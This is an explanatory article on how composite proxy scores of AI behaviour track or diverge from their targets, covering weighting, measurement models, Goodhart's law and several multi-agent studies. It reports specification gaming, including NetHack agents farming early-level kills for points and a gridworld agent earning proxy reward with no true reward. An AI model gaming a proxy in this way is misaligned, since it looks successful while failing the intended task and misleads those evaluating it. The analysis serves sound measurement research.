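# When composite proxy measures of AI behaviour track or diverge from their intended targets

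## Proxies, targets and composite scores

A composite proxy measure is a single number, combining several measured quantities, that researchers use in place of a property they cannot measure directly. In work on artificial intelligence, the property is usually some feature of behaviour, such as how cooperative an agent is when it has to share resources with others. Researchers can count the gifts, attacks and broken promises recorded in a log and combine the counts into a cooperativeness score. That score may never have measured cooperativeness, or it may have measured it well enough until somebody began training agents to raise the score.

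The *target* is the property that researchers want to know about. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. A *composite score* is a proxy that combines several measurements, called *components*, into one number. Some components, such as the number of resource transfers, are *direct observables*, meaning events or quantities that anyone can read from the logs without weighting or judgement.

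In the 1987 computer game NetHack, players explore a dungeon and try to reach "Ascension", which wins the game. Ascension happens too rarely for a program to learn from, so researchers commonly train programs on the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. Ascension is the target, and the score is a composite proxy for it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, which earned points without bringing them closer to Ascension.

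The usual way to train on such a score is *reinforcement learning*. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy* to increase the expected reward. The policy sets the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

### The weighted sum

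Most composite scores have the form

S = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₖ·xₖ

where the x's are the components and the w's are weights. A component that counts against the target, such as attacks in a score for cooperation, gets a negative weight.

The components need a common scale before anyone adds them. Suppose an agent transfers 40 units of food per game and breaks 10% of its promises. With equal weights on the raw numbers, it scores 40 − 0.1 = 39.9. An agent that transferred as much but broke every promise would score 39, so promise-breaking hardly affects the result. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for statisticians who rank countries, lists several remedies, two of which are common. A z-score subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean), so an agent with 40 transfers in a group with mean 30 and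 standard deviation 5 gets a 2. Min-max scaling subtracts the group's lowest value and divides by the range, so if the group runs from 20 to 45, the same agent gets 0.8.

With both remedies, an agent's score can change just because other agents joined the comparison, since the mean, the minimum and the range all depend on the whole group. One outlier with 220 transfers would lower our agent's score from 0.8 to 0.1. And if researchers recompute z-scores at every stage of training, the group's average is always zero, however much the agents have improved or got worse. To track a score over time, researchers have to set the scale once and use it at every stage.

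The OECD handbook describes weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them. It also notes that people usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, while a weighted sum uses it as a rate of exchange. With a weight of 0.6 on transfers and 0.4 on promises kept, an agent that keeps promises one standard deviation less often can make up the loss by transferring two thirds of a standard deviation more food. Whoever set the weights may not have intended that trade-off. Equal weights have the same problem because they also set a rate of exchange, and they can count one thing twice if two components are near-duplicates.

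### Symptoms and conventions

Two composites can share this formula but differ in kind. Bollen and Bauldry (2011) distinguished these kinds for the social sciences in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, and their distinction also applies to composites of AI behaviour.

In one case the components are symptoms of a single underlying trait. The trait comes first and produces them, so that each component obeys

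xᵢ = λᵢ·T + eᵢ

where T is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the trait shows in that component, and eᵢ is noise. This is the *reflective* model. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* traces it to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error.

In the other case, the components define the measured quantity by convention. If a "cooperation index" is defined as half transfers and half promises kept, it is exactly that sum, with no noise term and no trait behind it. Many writers call this *formative* measurement, though they also use that word for other models. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on psychiatric criteria, calls it "measurement by fiat" and gives professional accreditation as an example.

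To tell symptoms apart from other components, Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining that the trait changes and asking whether all the components would change with it. Their example is how healthy people feel. If someone comes to feel healthier, their self-rated health and their satisfaction with their health should both go up, so those two are symptoms. A hospital stay last year would not change, but it may well have caused the person to feel less healthy. That puts it in an intermediate class that Bollen and Bauldry call causal indicators, which influence a trait that exists apart from them but do not fully determine it.

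The two kinds of composite need different tests. If sharing food, keeping promises and helping a stuck partner are all symptoms of a cooperative disposition, then agents high on one should tend to be high on the others, and dropping one component should only make the score less precise. The components of a composite by convention may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated, and dropping one changes what the score measures. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) lists more suitable evidence for this second kind: a reason for each component and weight, components that are themselves well measured, and results under other plausible choices. A researcher who instead applies the first test to it, starting with a broad definition and dropping whatever fails to correlate, will end with a consistent scale that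 measures something narrower under the original name.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a "refusal" composite of three AI benchmarks. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a language model refuses harmful requests. The third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation among the three was −0.18, so as scored they cannot all be indicators of one trait. Even so, 25 well-chosen test items reproduced the composite with a correlation of 0.79, which shows that a composite can be estimated efficiently even when it is incoherent. Rescoring the components so that they all pointed in the same direction made the composite coherent, but it then presumably measures how readily a model refuses, not whether it refuses the right requests.

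*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, contrasts psychologists, who suppose that a trait causes the test results, with builders of AI benchmarks, who mostly want to rank models on tasks. This suggests that many AI composites begin as conventions and are named after a trait later. A convention is fine as long as its users treat it as one. But if they call the number "cooperativeness", they are claiming something about the world outside the formula. The number is then a proxy, and someone has to compare it with its target. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, goes further and argues that the idea of components that create what they measure is hard to defend. Without settling that dispute, one can still ask the question Kruasom draws from it, which is whether the thing being measured exists apart from the chosen components and weights.

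### Four senses of tracking

A proxy can *track* its target in at least four senses. The two may be correlated across agents, so that when many agents are each measured once, those with a high proxy value tend to have a high target value. The proxy and target may rank the agents in the same order. They may move together while a single agent trains. Or the policy with the highest proxy value may also have the highest target value.

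All four senses hold if the proxy is the target in other units, meaning proxy = a × target + b, with a above zero and the same a and b for every policy at every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this case to show that a proxy can differ from its target in every number and still be harmless, because the order of the policies and the choice of the best one stay the same. Without that condition, some of the four senses can easily hold while others fail.

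Judging a proxy by correlation alone can be misleading, because a higher correlation can come with a less accurate ranking. For example, if five agents have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and target values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the correlation is 0.9, but the proxy picks the wrong agent as the best. If the target values are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the correlation is slightly lower, about 0.89, but the proxy ranks all five agents correctly.

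Comparing agents with each other doesn't show how the proxy and target change over time. For example, three agents might start with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 1, 2 and 3, then finish with proxy scores of 4, 5 and 6 and target values of 0, 1 and 2. The correlation across agents is +1 both times, even though every agent's proxy score rose by three while its target value fell by one.

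The case that matters most in training involves only one agent. Suppose researchers save five copies of the agent, called checkpoints, at successive points in training and measure both quantities for each.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between proxy and target is +1 over the first three checkpoints, 0 over all five, and −1 over the last three. A researcher who stopped measuring at checkpoint 3 would have reported a perfect proxy in good faith. The correlation of 0 is also misleading, because it makes the two quantities look unrelated when the relation is exact in each half and changes sign at checkpoint 3. Of the ten pairs of checkpoints, proxy and target agree on the order of four and disagree on four, and the target values are equal in the other two. Choosing the checkpoint with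 the highest proxy value selects the fifth, where the target is back at its starting value, instead of the third, where it was best.

*Divergence* is the failure of a proxy to agree with its target, in whichever sense of agreement is at issue. *Decoupling*, the special case in the table, is divergence that appears during training after a period of agreement. The distinction matters because many proxies never agree with their targets at all. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a small simulated world trained for 500 episodes on a proxy reward alone. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout training, and its final policy earned 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. A second agent, which trained for 800 episodes with an added constraint, also earned 23 on the proxy but earned 2 on the true reward. This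 is one toy environment and 2 is a small number, but the proxy score was the same for an agent that did some of the intended work and one that did none.

If a proxy and its target share a scale and never differ by more than ε on any policy the agent could adopt, then the policy that scores highest on the proxy falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable target score. In the worst case, the proxy score is ε too high for the selected policy and ε too low for the best one. The difficulty is that the error must stay within ε on every policy the agent could adopt. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an error that looks small on the examples people have tested may be much larger on the policies that optimisation reaches.

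### Goodhart's law and optimisation pressure

People often cite Goodhart's law for cases like checkpoints 4 and 5. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He used the same wording three decades later when he applied the law to inflation in the euro area (Goodhart, 2006). He later said in an interview, Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

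The popular form of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. Writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she said, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the thing people aim at, such as an exam result. In the vocabulary of proxies and targets, that is a *proxy* that someone has begun to optimise. Her version is also stronger than Goodhart's, because he wrote only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. Much of the argument over composite scores depends on which version people have in mind.

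The AI counterpart of Goodhart's "pressure" is *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly researchers select or train agents, policies or outputs for a high proxy score. Picking the better of two answers is light pressure, and a long training run is usually heavy. One common measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy and the policy it started from. To calculate it, researchers take the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If a policy used to choose between two actions at 50:50 and now chooses at 90:10, the KL divergence is about 0.37. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, but it doesn't show whether the target rose or fell.

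To test whether a proxy tracks its target, experimenters need a stand-in for the target. They often use a *gold reward*, a reference score that they withhold from training and treat as the truth. Experimenters choose which score to treat as gold, and that score may itself be a composite. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) describes agents that help a group solve a block-weighing puzzle. The agents train on a proxy for task success, and the gold reward used to evaluate them is the sum of task accuracy and a measure of how far the group has reached a shared understanding.

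### Two games

Research on cooperation relies heavily on two games. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

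The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. Each of n players has an endowment and chooses how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, larger than 1 and smaller than n, and divides it equally among the players. With four players, ten units each and r = 2, everyone finishes with 20 if all contribute everything and with 10 if nobody contributes. But each unit a player contributes returns only half a unit to that player. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player finishes with 25 and the others with 15 each.

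Both are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. They suit the study of proxies because they yield direct observables, such as the number of cooperative moves or the units in the pot. Even these observables do not fully capture the target. For example, an agent that always cooperates and an agent that cooperates only until its partner defects produce identical logs if the partner never defects.

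### Where the views part

The OECD handbook describes a long-standing disagreement among statisticians. "Aggregators" hold that a single summary number can capture something real and gets attention that a table would not. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary. AI researchers are similarly divided, with some holding that one composite score can be made good enough and others that the components should stay separate. People who read Goodhart's law in its strong form reject both positions, because they think optimising any proxy stops it from tracking its target, however many parts it has. A fourth view is that how a score was produced matters less than whether it has passed checks against something other than itself.

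Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste or purpose, but much of it depends on facts. One factual question is whether the agreement between proxy and target that researchers see early in training usually lasts. If it does, the strong reading of Goodhart's law is too pessimistic. If it usually fails, a well-built composite is safe only until someone trains on it. Another question is whether a score measures what it is named after, since a "cooperation" score that never measured cooperation didn't agree with its target to begin with. Answering either question requires knowing what kind of check could show the answer.

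## The case for a single composite score

Suppose a researcher tries two sets of instructions on a group of AI agents. Under the first, the agents finish 90% of their work and fight twice. Under the second, they finish 80% and never fight. To choose between the sets, the researcher has to decide how much finished work would make up for a fight. Defenders of composite scores argue that nobody can avoid this decision. Researchers who don't write down weights still apply them, perhaps different ones from week to week. A written formula applies the same weights every time, and critics can see them and dispute them.

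A single score is most clearly needed when a program makes the choice. An automated search may compare dozens or thousands of candidates, and it needs a rule for ranking any two of them. People face a similar problem when they compare many cases. In *Teams Without Teams*, Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026) measured how team-like the editing of 52,437 Wikipedia articles was, month by month. They derived indicators from the edit logs, such as the share of edits that follow another person's edit within a set time, and summarised them in one "teamness" score. The score did not replace the indicators, which they kept available for separate use.

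Ranking two candidates requires no weights when one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Any weighted sum in which doing better on a component raises the score will rank the dominant candidate higher. A composite is needed only when each candidate is better than the other on some component.

### Averaging out noise

The second argument for composites is statistical. Any single measurement of behaviour contains error. For example, an agent may give away little food in a game because it found little. If several components reflect the same trait and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cancels part of the error and keeps the signal from the trait.

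To see how much averaging helps, suppose each component equals the target plus an error, xᵢ = T + eᵢ, where the errors are uncorrelated with the target, and the target and each error have variance 1. A single component then has variance 2, and its correlation with the target is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Averaging four components leaves the target's variance at 1 but reduces the error variance to 1/4 if the four errors are independent. The correlation with the target rises to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

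Most of that gain depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, the averaged error has variance (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, and the mean of four components correlates with the target at only 0.78. Ten components with independent errors would give a correlation of 0.95, but with these correlated errors even a thousand could not raise it above 0.82, because averaging does not remove the error that all components share. Shared error is easy to introduce. If one language model grades agents for generosity, honesty and helpfulness, and is biased towards fluent talkers, it will overrate the same agents on all three.

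The argument also applies only to components that are symptoms. In a composite by convention, averaging over repeated games still makes each component more precise, but that is no reason to add one component to another. A defender of such a composite has to rely on the first argument, that somebody must choose and needs a rule.

### A score that steers a search

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) rely on that first argument in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They wanted a program to discover good rules for a society of language-model agents, so they needed a number for the program to maximise.

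Their society has six agents on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. An agent can therefore survive by working harder than the others or by sabotaging them. All six follow a "constitution", a list of written rules in order of priority.

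The *Stability Score* of a game is

S = max(0, 0.5·P + 0.3·V − 0.2·C)

Productivity, P, is the average completion of the two projects, from 0 to 1. Survival, V, is the number of agents alive at the end divided by six. Conflict, C, is the number of aggressive actions divided by ten, capped at 1, so the first ten actions each lower the composite score by the same amount and any further ones have no effect on it.

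Kumar and colleagues base their weights on moral philosophy and welfare economics. Productivity gets the largest weight because they treat collective output as primary, as a utilitarian would. The survival term reflects the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, and the conflict term penalises harm to others. They chose a weighted sum because it is easy to interpret and suits search methods that need only a score.

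The paper also explains why it does not simply count the resources deposited. One reason is that a total does not detect free-riders who leave all the work to one agent. But the Stability Score does not detect them either, since none of its terms depends on how evenly the agents share the work. The survival term, V, has a weight of 0.3 but can add at most 0.1 to the score. The Overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so V cannot exceed one third however well the agents treat each other. The highest possible score is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

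The search uses an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model supplies the mutations. The program picks an existing constitution, usually one of the better ones, and prompts GPT-OSS-120B to improve it. It then runs the new constitution in two simulated games, averages the results and uses that score to decide whether to keep it. Three populations evolve separately, and every five rounds the best fifth of each moves to a neighbouring population. After 30 rounds, the program selects the constitution with the highest score.

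The starting constitution, a set of rules for agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources, scored 0. The best score reached 0.254 in round 11, 0.517 in round 18 and 0.577 in round 23, when the search produced a rule that agents carrying a needed resource should deposit it at once. Kumar and colleagues compared the winning constitution with the starting one, a short human-written one ("be helpful, be harmless, be honest") and one that Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt. Each figure is the average of ten games.

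| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Stability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Human-written | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules scored 123% higher than the human-written ones and 67% higher than Claude's. Messages and gifts made up 62.2% of actions under the human-written rules but only 0.9% under the evolved ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents who share precise rules can predict each other and have little need to talk.

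This result supports the case for a single score. The search used the score to decide which constitutions to keep, and it found a strategy that neither the human-written rules nor Claude's contained. The gain also held up fairly well on retesting. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, so some drop from 0.577 was expected, but the average over ten games (two of them from the search itself) was still 0.556.

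Two details weaken this case. The program selected constitutions on a single score, but when it asked the language model for improvements, it also supplied the productivity and conflict figures, which helped the model work out what to fix. The comparison with Claude is also less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as knowing the objective, but the prompt they print explains the game without mentioning the Stability Score or its formula. Claude was writing sensible rules for a game with "no explicit winner", while the search was optimising the formula used to compare them.

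The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the published rules of the game. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and because the Overseer keeps eliminating agents, the whole group has at most 180 turns, but the two projects need 300 units. Even agents that only gathered could not complete 91% of the work, so productivity must depend on some rule or scaling missing from the published description. This matters because the whole gap of 0.307 between the evolved and human-written rules comes from productivity.

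### A score that selects training data

A composite can also influence what a model learns. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade other agents to cooperate, and used a weighted score to judge the quality of the training data.

The data came from the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. The members of each team discuss what to do and then vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. A team that defects alone gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, three of which count for more. A larger model, Kimi-K2, supplied examples of cooperative argument from 10,000 games, and each game received a score of

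0.3 × adherence + 0.3 × welfare + 0.2 × influence + 0.2 × robustness

Adherence is the share of rounds in which the team cooperated. Welfare is the two teams' combined points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Influence measures how often the opponents cooperated after the team did, with a bonus when they switched from defection. Robustness is how often the team cooperated immediately after the opponents defected.

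Under the formula, a team that always cooperates against opponents who always defect gets full marks for adherence and robustness, half marks for welfare and none for influence, for a total of 0.65. A tit-for-tat team, which cooperates once and then copies its opponents' last move, scores about 0.04. Hsing and colleagues intended this gap because they wanted to reward principled cooperation over tit-for-tat. But against these opponents, adherence and robustness are almost the same quantity, so half the total weight falls on one behaviour.

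The trained model changed how groups behaved. In scenarios that the training had not covered, a team of five unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained model raised the rate to 62.2%, and a team of five trained agents reached 95.6%. A team of five agents trained in the same way on general reasoning problems reached only 31%. In a public goods game, which has no voting, the contributions of unmodified agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of trained agents went from zero to four.

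These outcomes are directly observable, so they don't depend on the weights. It is less clear how much the composite contributed to them. Hsing and colleagues don't give a minimum score for keeping a game, and the 300,000 examples they report equal 10,000 games times 30 examples each, so there is no sign that they discarded any. The instructions to Kimi-K2 also required every example to end in a vote for cooperation. Comparing models trained with and without the score would settle the matter, but their experiments don't include this comparison. In any case, filtering examples by a score puts much less optimisation pressure on the score than training a model to raise it.

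### One scale for social intelligence

Researchers chose the weights for both of these scores by judgement. Another approach is to use the data to test whether one number is enough. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) does this for social intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve objectives among other agents in situations that mix cooperation and competition.

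Eight language models played 928 matches across five games, with two to five players in each match. The games involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, surviving a shoot-out and picking the highest number that nobody else picks. In every round, the players exchanged messages, then privately predicted each other's moves, then acted.

From the results, Shoresh and colleagues estimated an Elo rating for each model, as chess federations do for players. If model i has rating wᵢ and model j has rating wⱼ, the probability that i does better is

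1 / (1 + 10^((wⱼ − wᵢ)/400))

The scores come from comparing models that met in the same match and models that played separately against identical opponents. The second comparison matters because a disruptive player can lower everyone's result, and without it that player's partners would look equally bad. GPT-5 scored highest, at 1603, and Mistral Small lowest, at 1420. Under the scoring formula, that gap means GPT-5 has a 74% chance of doing better, and Mistral Small did come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

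Shoresh and colleagues measure how well the ratings predict results using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen win received a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. ROC-AUC isn't the share of variance explained, which they don't report. A single rating for each model gave 0.67, and separate adjustments for each game raised this only to 0.69. Giving each model up to seven hidden skills, which could matter more in some games than in others, produced values between 0.67 and 0.70.

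A single scale predicts results modestly, and adding more skills barely improves the prediction. This gives the composite view limited support, although rankings vary between games. GPT-5 ranked first in four games but fourth in the scheduling game. On average, the ranking in a single game put about 84% of model pairs in the same order as the overall ranking.

Shoresh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the single number is only a partial description. They also measured seven features of play in each match, including how accurately an agent predicted others, how far its messages influenced them and how well it learned from earlier rounds. Differences in these features predicted the results with an ROC-AUC of 0.75, or 0.82 when the weights could vary by game. This improves prediction, but it doesn't show that one scale is too few, because the ratings are fixed for each model, while the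 features describe how agents played in the match being predicted. Comparing one hidden skill with seven is a fairer test of how many scales are needed, and the difference there was negligible.

Their data also show the benefit of averaging. When the same model played the same type of game under two different cover stories, its two feature profiles correlated at 0.39. When they averaged over all the games first, the correlation rose to 0.80. Profiles of different models stayed essentially uncorrelated, so averaging removed noise without making the models look alike.

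The study has several limits. Another language model graded influence, planning and learning on a scale from 0 to 3, and a second grader gave exactly the same grade only 54% of the time. Shoresh and colleagues have not yet checked the grades against human judgement. Eight models are also few for deciding how many dimensions a trait has. Finally, their scale is estimated from wins and losses, so its success doesn't show that adding up components with chosen weights would produce the same ranking.

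### Scoring the game instead of the player

Researchers can sometimes derive a score from the structure of a problem, without choosing weights. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, did this for games in which each player picks a strategy and the combination determines the payoffs. They show that every such game splits in exactly one way into a common-interest game, where all players receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their index is the share of the variation in payoffs that belongs to the zero-sum part, and it runs from 0 for pure common interest to 1 for pure conflict.

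For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's average payoff over the four outcomes is 2.25. Subtracting this average leaves 0.75 for mutual cooperation, −1.25 for mutual defection, 2.75 for a lone defector and −2.25 for a lone cooperator. In each outcome, the common-interest part is the average of the two players' adjusted payoffs, and the zero-sum part is each player's difference from that average.

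| Outcome | Payoffs minus the average | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second defects | −2.25, 2.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the first defects | 2.75, −2.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | −1.25, −1.25 | −1.25, −1.25 | 0, 0 |

The squares of the zero-sum numbers add up to 25 and the squares of the common-interest numbers add up to 4.5, so the index is 25/29.5, or about 0.85. This makes the game strongly competitive. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4, the index falls to about 0.74. For a four-player public goods game with a doubled pot, the formula in the online appendix by Demuynck and colleagues gives 0.75.

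The index describes the game, not the players. It is 0.85 whether both agents always cooperate or both always defect. A researcher can use it to choose test environments or to judge how impressive a given level of cooperation is, but not to tell which agent is more cooperative.

Even as a description of games, the index from Demuynck and colleagues measures only how much players' interests conflict when they cannot pay each other. They present three games with the same "coco value", an older summary that gives the payoffs players should reach if they can make binding side payments. The index for those games is 0, 0.51 and 0.997. With side payments, all three lead to the same result, but without them the third is almost pure conflict.

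Across several well-known classes of games, Demuynck and colleagues found that people behaved more cooperatively where the index was lower. In one type of contest, for example, raising a parameter from 1 to 4 raised the index from 0.24 to 0.43, and people in an earlier experiment had spent more on fighting in the second version. In a separate test, *Spillover effects of cooperative behaviour when switching tasks* (Maggian and Spinola, 2024) had people repeatedly play two prisoner's dilemmas with indices of 0.9 and 0.7, created by changing only the common-interest part. Both men and women cooperated significantly more in the game with the lower index.

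Maggian and Spinola also showed some participants the payoffs already split into the two parts. This raised cooperation in the 0.9 game but not in the 0.7 game, although it left the payoffs, and so the index, unchanged. The index also seems to miss some features of the payoffs that matter to players, even though its formula has no chosen weights. On a set of prisoner's dilemmas assembled by the economist Mengel, it correlated at 0.64 with the risk of cooperating against a defector, but at −0.01 with the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Maggian and Spinola cite an experiment by Gächter and colleagues in which greater temptation reduced cooperation more than greater risk did.

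### Changing the weights

When researchers choose the weights, an obvious test is to try other weights and see whether the conclusions change. Equal weights are a natural alternative because they remove any suspicion that somebody tuned the numbers. The test takes little work if the researchers have published the components.

Kumar and colleagues report that the evolved rules beat the human-written ones, and the human-written ones beat the adversarial ones, under all 27 combinations of weights they tried. They didn't try equal weights, but those scores can be calculated from the published components. With a weight of one third on each component, the adversarial rules still score 0, the human-written rules 0.21, Claude's rules 0.25 and the evolved rules 0.42. The order doesn't change, but the evolved rules' lead over the human-written ones falls from 123% to about 97%.

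The evolved rules match the human-written ones on survival and conflict and beat them on productivity, and the human-written rules beat the adversarial ones on all three. No choice of positive weights could have reversed this order, so the 27 combinations that Kumar and colleagues tried added nothing to what their results table already showed. They left out the only close comparison, which is between Claude's rules and the human-written ones. Claude's rules were more productive but caused some conflict, so the human-written rules move ahead once conflict counts for more than about 2.3 times as much as productivity. That is well outside the range of weights they tried.

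The formula involves other choices besides the weights. It divides the number of aggressive actions by ten before capping it, so a single attack adds little to the conflict penalty. Claude's rules led to about nine aggressive actions in ten games. If one such action were enough for the maximum penalty, and those nine occurred in more than half of the games, Claude's rules would score below the human-written ones even with the original weights. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues recommend a similar check for their teamness indicators, where the result may depend on how quickly one edit must follow another to count as a response. A thorough test would vary these choices along with the weights.

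When the score has guided a search, rescoring the finished results shows only how the rules that the search found would rank under other weights. A search that used those weights from the start might have kept different rules, and finding out would require running the search again.

Passing even the thorough version of the recalculation shows only that a ranking is robust, meaning that it doesn't depend on debatable choices in the formula. The score may still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure the intended property. Suppose a "cooperativeness" score combines the number, length and politeness of an agent's messages. If talkative agents are high on all three, the ranking will stay the same whatever the weights, even if the most talkative agent never shares anything. The recalculation uses only these three components, so it can't show whether the score measures cooperativeness or talkativeness.

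## The case for reporting the components separately

For some researchers, the published components are the result, and adding them up only throws information away.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, stated this view in a form that later studies have adopted. A lone agent that learns from rewards has an obvious measure of success, the total reward it collects. But for a group whose members' interests partly conflict, they wrote, "there is no scalar metric", meaning no single number, "that can adequately track the state of the system". They used four numbers instead, which they called efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

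### Four measures of a group

Suppose N agents play an episode of T time steps, and agent i collects a total reward of Rᵢ. The four measures, each averaged over episodes, are

Efficiency = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T

Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability = (Σᵢ tᵢ) / N

Peace = (N·T − Z) / T

Here tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects a reward, and Z is the total number of steps that all agents spend out of the game after an attack.

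Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality in economics. Sustainability is high if agents are still finding rewards late in the episode. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it equals N if nobody attacks.

Two agents who collect 10 each have the same efficiency as two who collect 20 and 0, but their equality differs. The first pair has no gap, so its equality is 1. In the second pair, the double sum counts the gap of 20 once in each direction, which makes 40, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, so equality is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5. The minimum for N agents is 1/N, so a score of 0.5 means that one agent collected everything in a pair, but it means much milder inequality in a group of twelve.

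### A commons that collapsed and recovered

The agents in the 2017 experiment walked around a map collecting apples. At each step, an apple had a 1% chance of regrowing in an empty spot if one or two others were nearby, 5% if there were three or four, and 10% if there were more. If the agents stripped an area, nothing grew there until the game reset after 1,000 steps. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps, which didn't directly change either agent's reward. Each agent learned independently, using only the reward from apples it collected.

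Perolat and colleagues describe three phases. The first, which they call "naïvety", lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and left so many apples uneaten that efficiency was close to its highest value. They gained nothing from the beam and stopped using it, so peace rose. Sustainability was already falling because the agents were getting better at finding apples.

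In the next phase, the "tragedy", efficiency and sustainability fell together as the agents learned to harvest so fast that they had stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

From about episode 1,500, in the phase called "maturity", efficiency and sustainability recovered together and ended slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned that shooting a rival left more apples for themselves, and with fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples had time to grow back. In a separate run without the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower.

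A composite of efficiency and sustainability would give this group about the same score at the start and at the end, even though its members hardly interacted at the start and were keeping the orchard alive by shooting each other at the end. Adding peace to the composite would distinguish the two stages, but the weight given to peace would determine whether the third phase counted as progress or decline.

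The experiment therefore supports the claim about scalars as a claim about description. It doesn't show that a single number is useless for making a choice, which is mainly why defenders of composites want one. For example, someone who cares only about apples can rightly use efficiency to choose.

### From apples to language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one of its three scenarios, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. A run lasts at most 12 months.

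Piatti and colleagues kept equality and replaced or redefined the rest. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Gain is the average catch per agent. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of 600 tons, the most it could take at 50 tons a month. Over-usage is the share of catches above the sustainable limit. These are some of their averages over the three scenarios, for models that were current in 2024:

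| Model | Survival rate | Survival time | Gain | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
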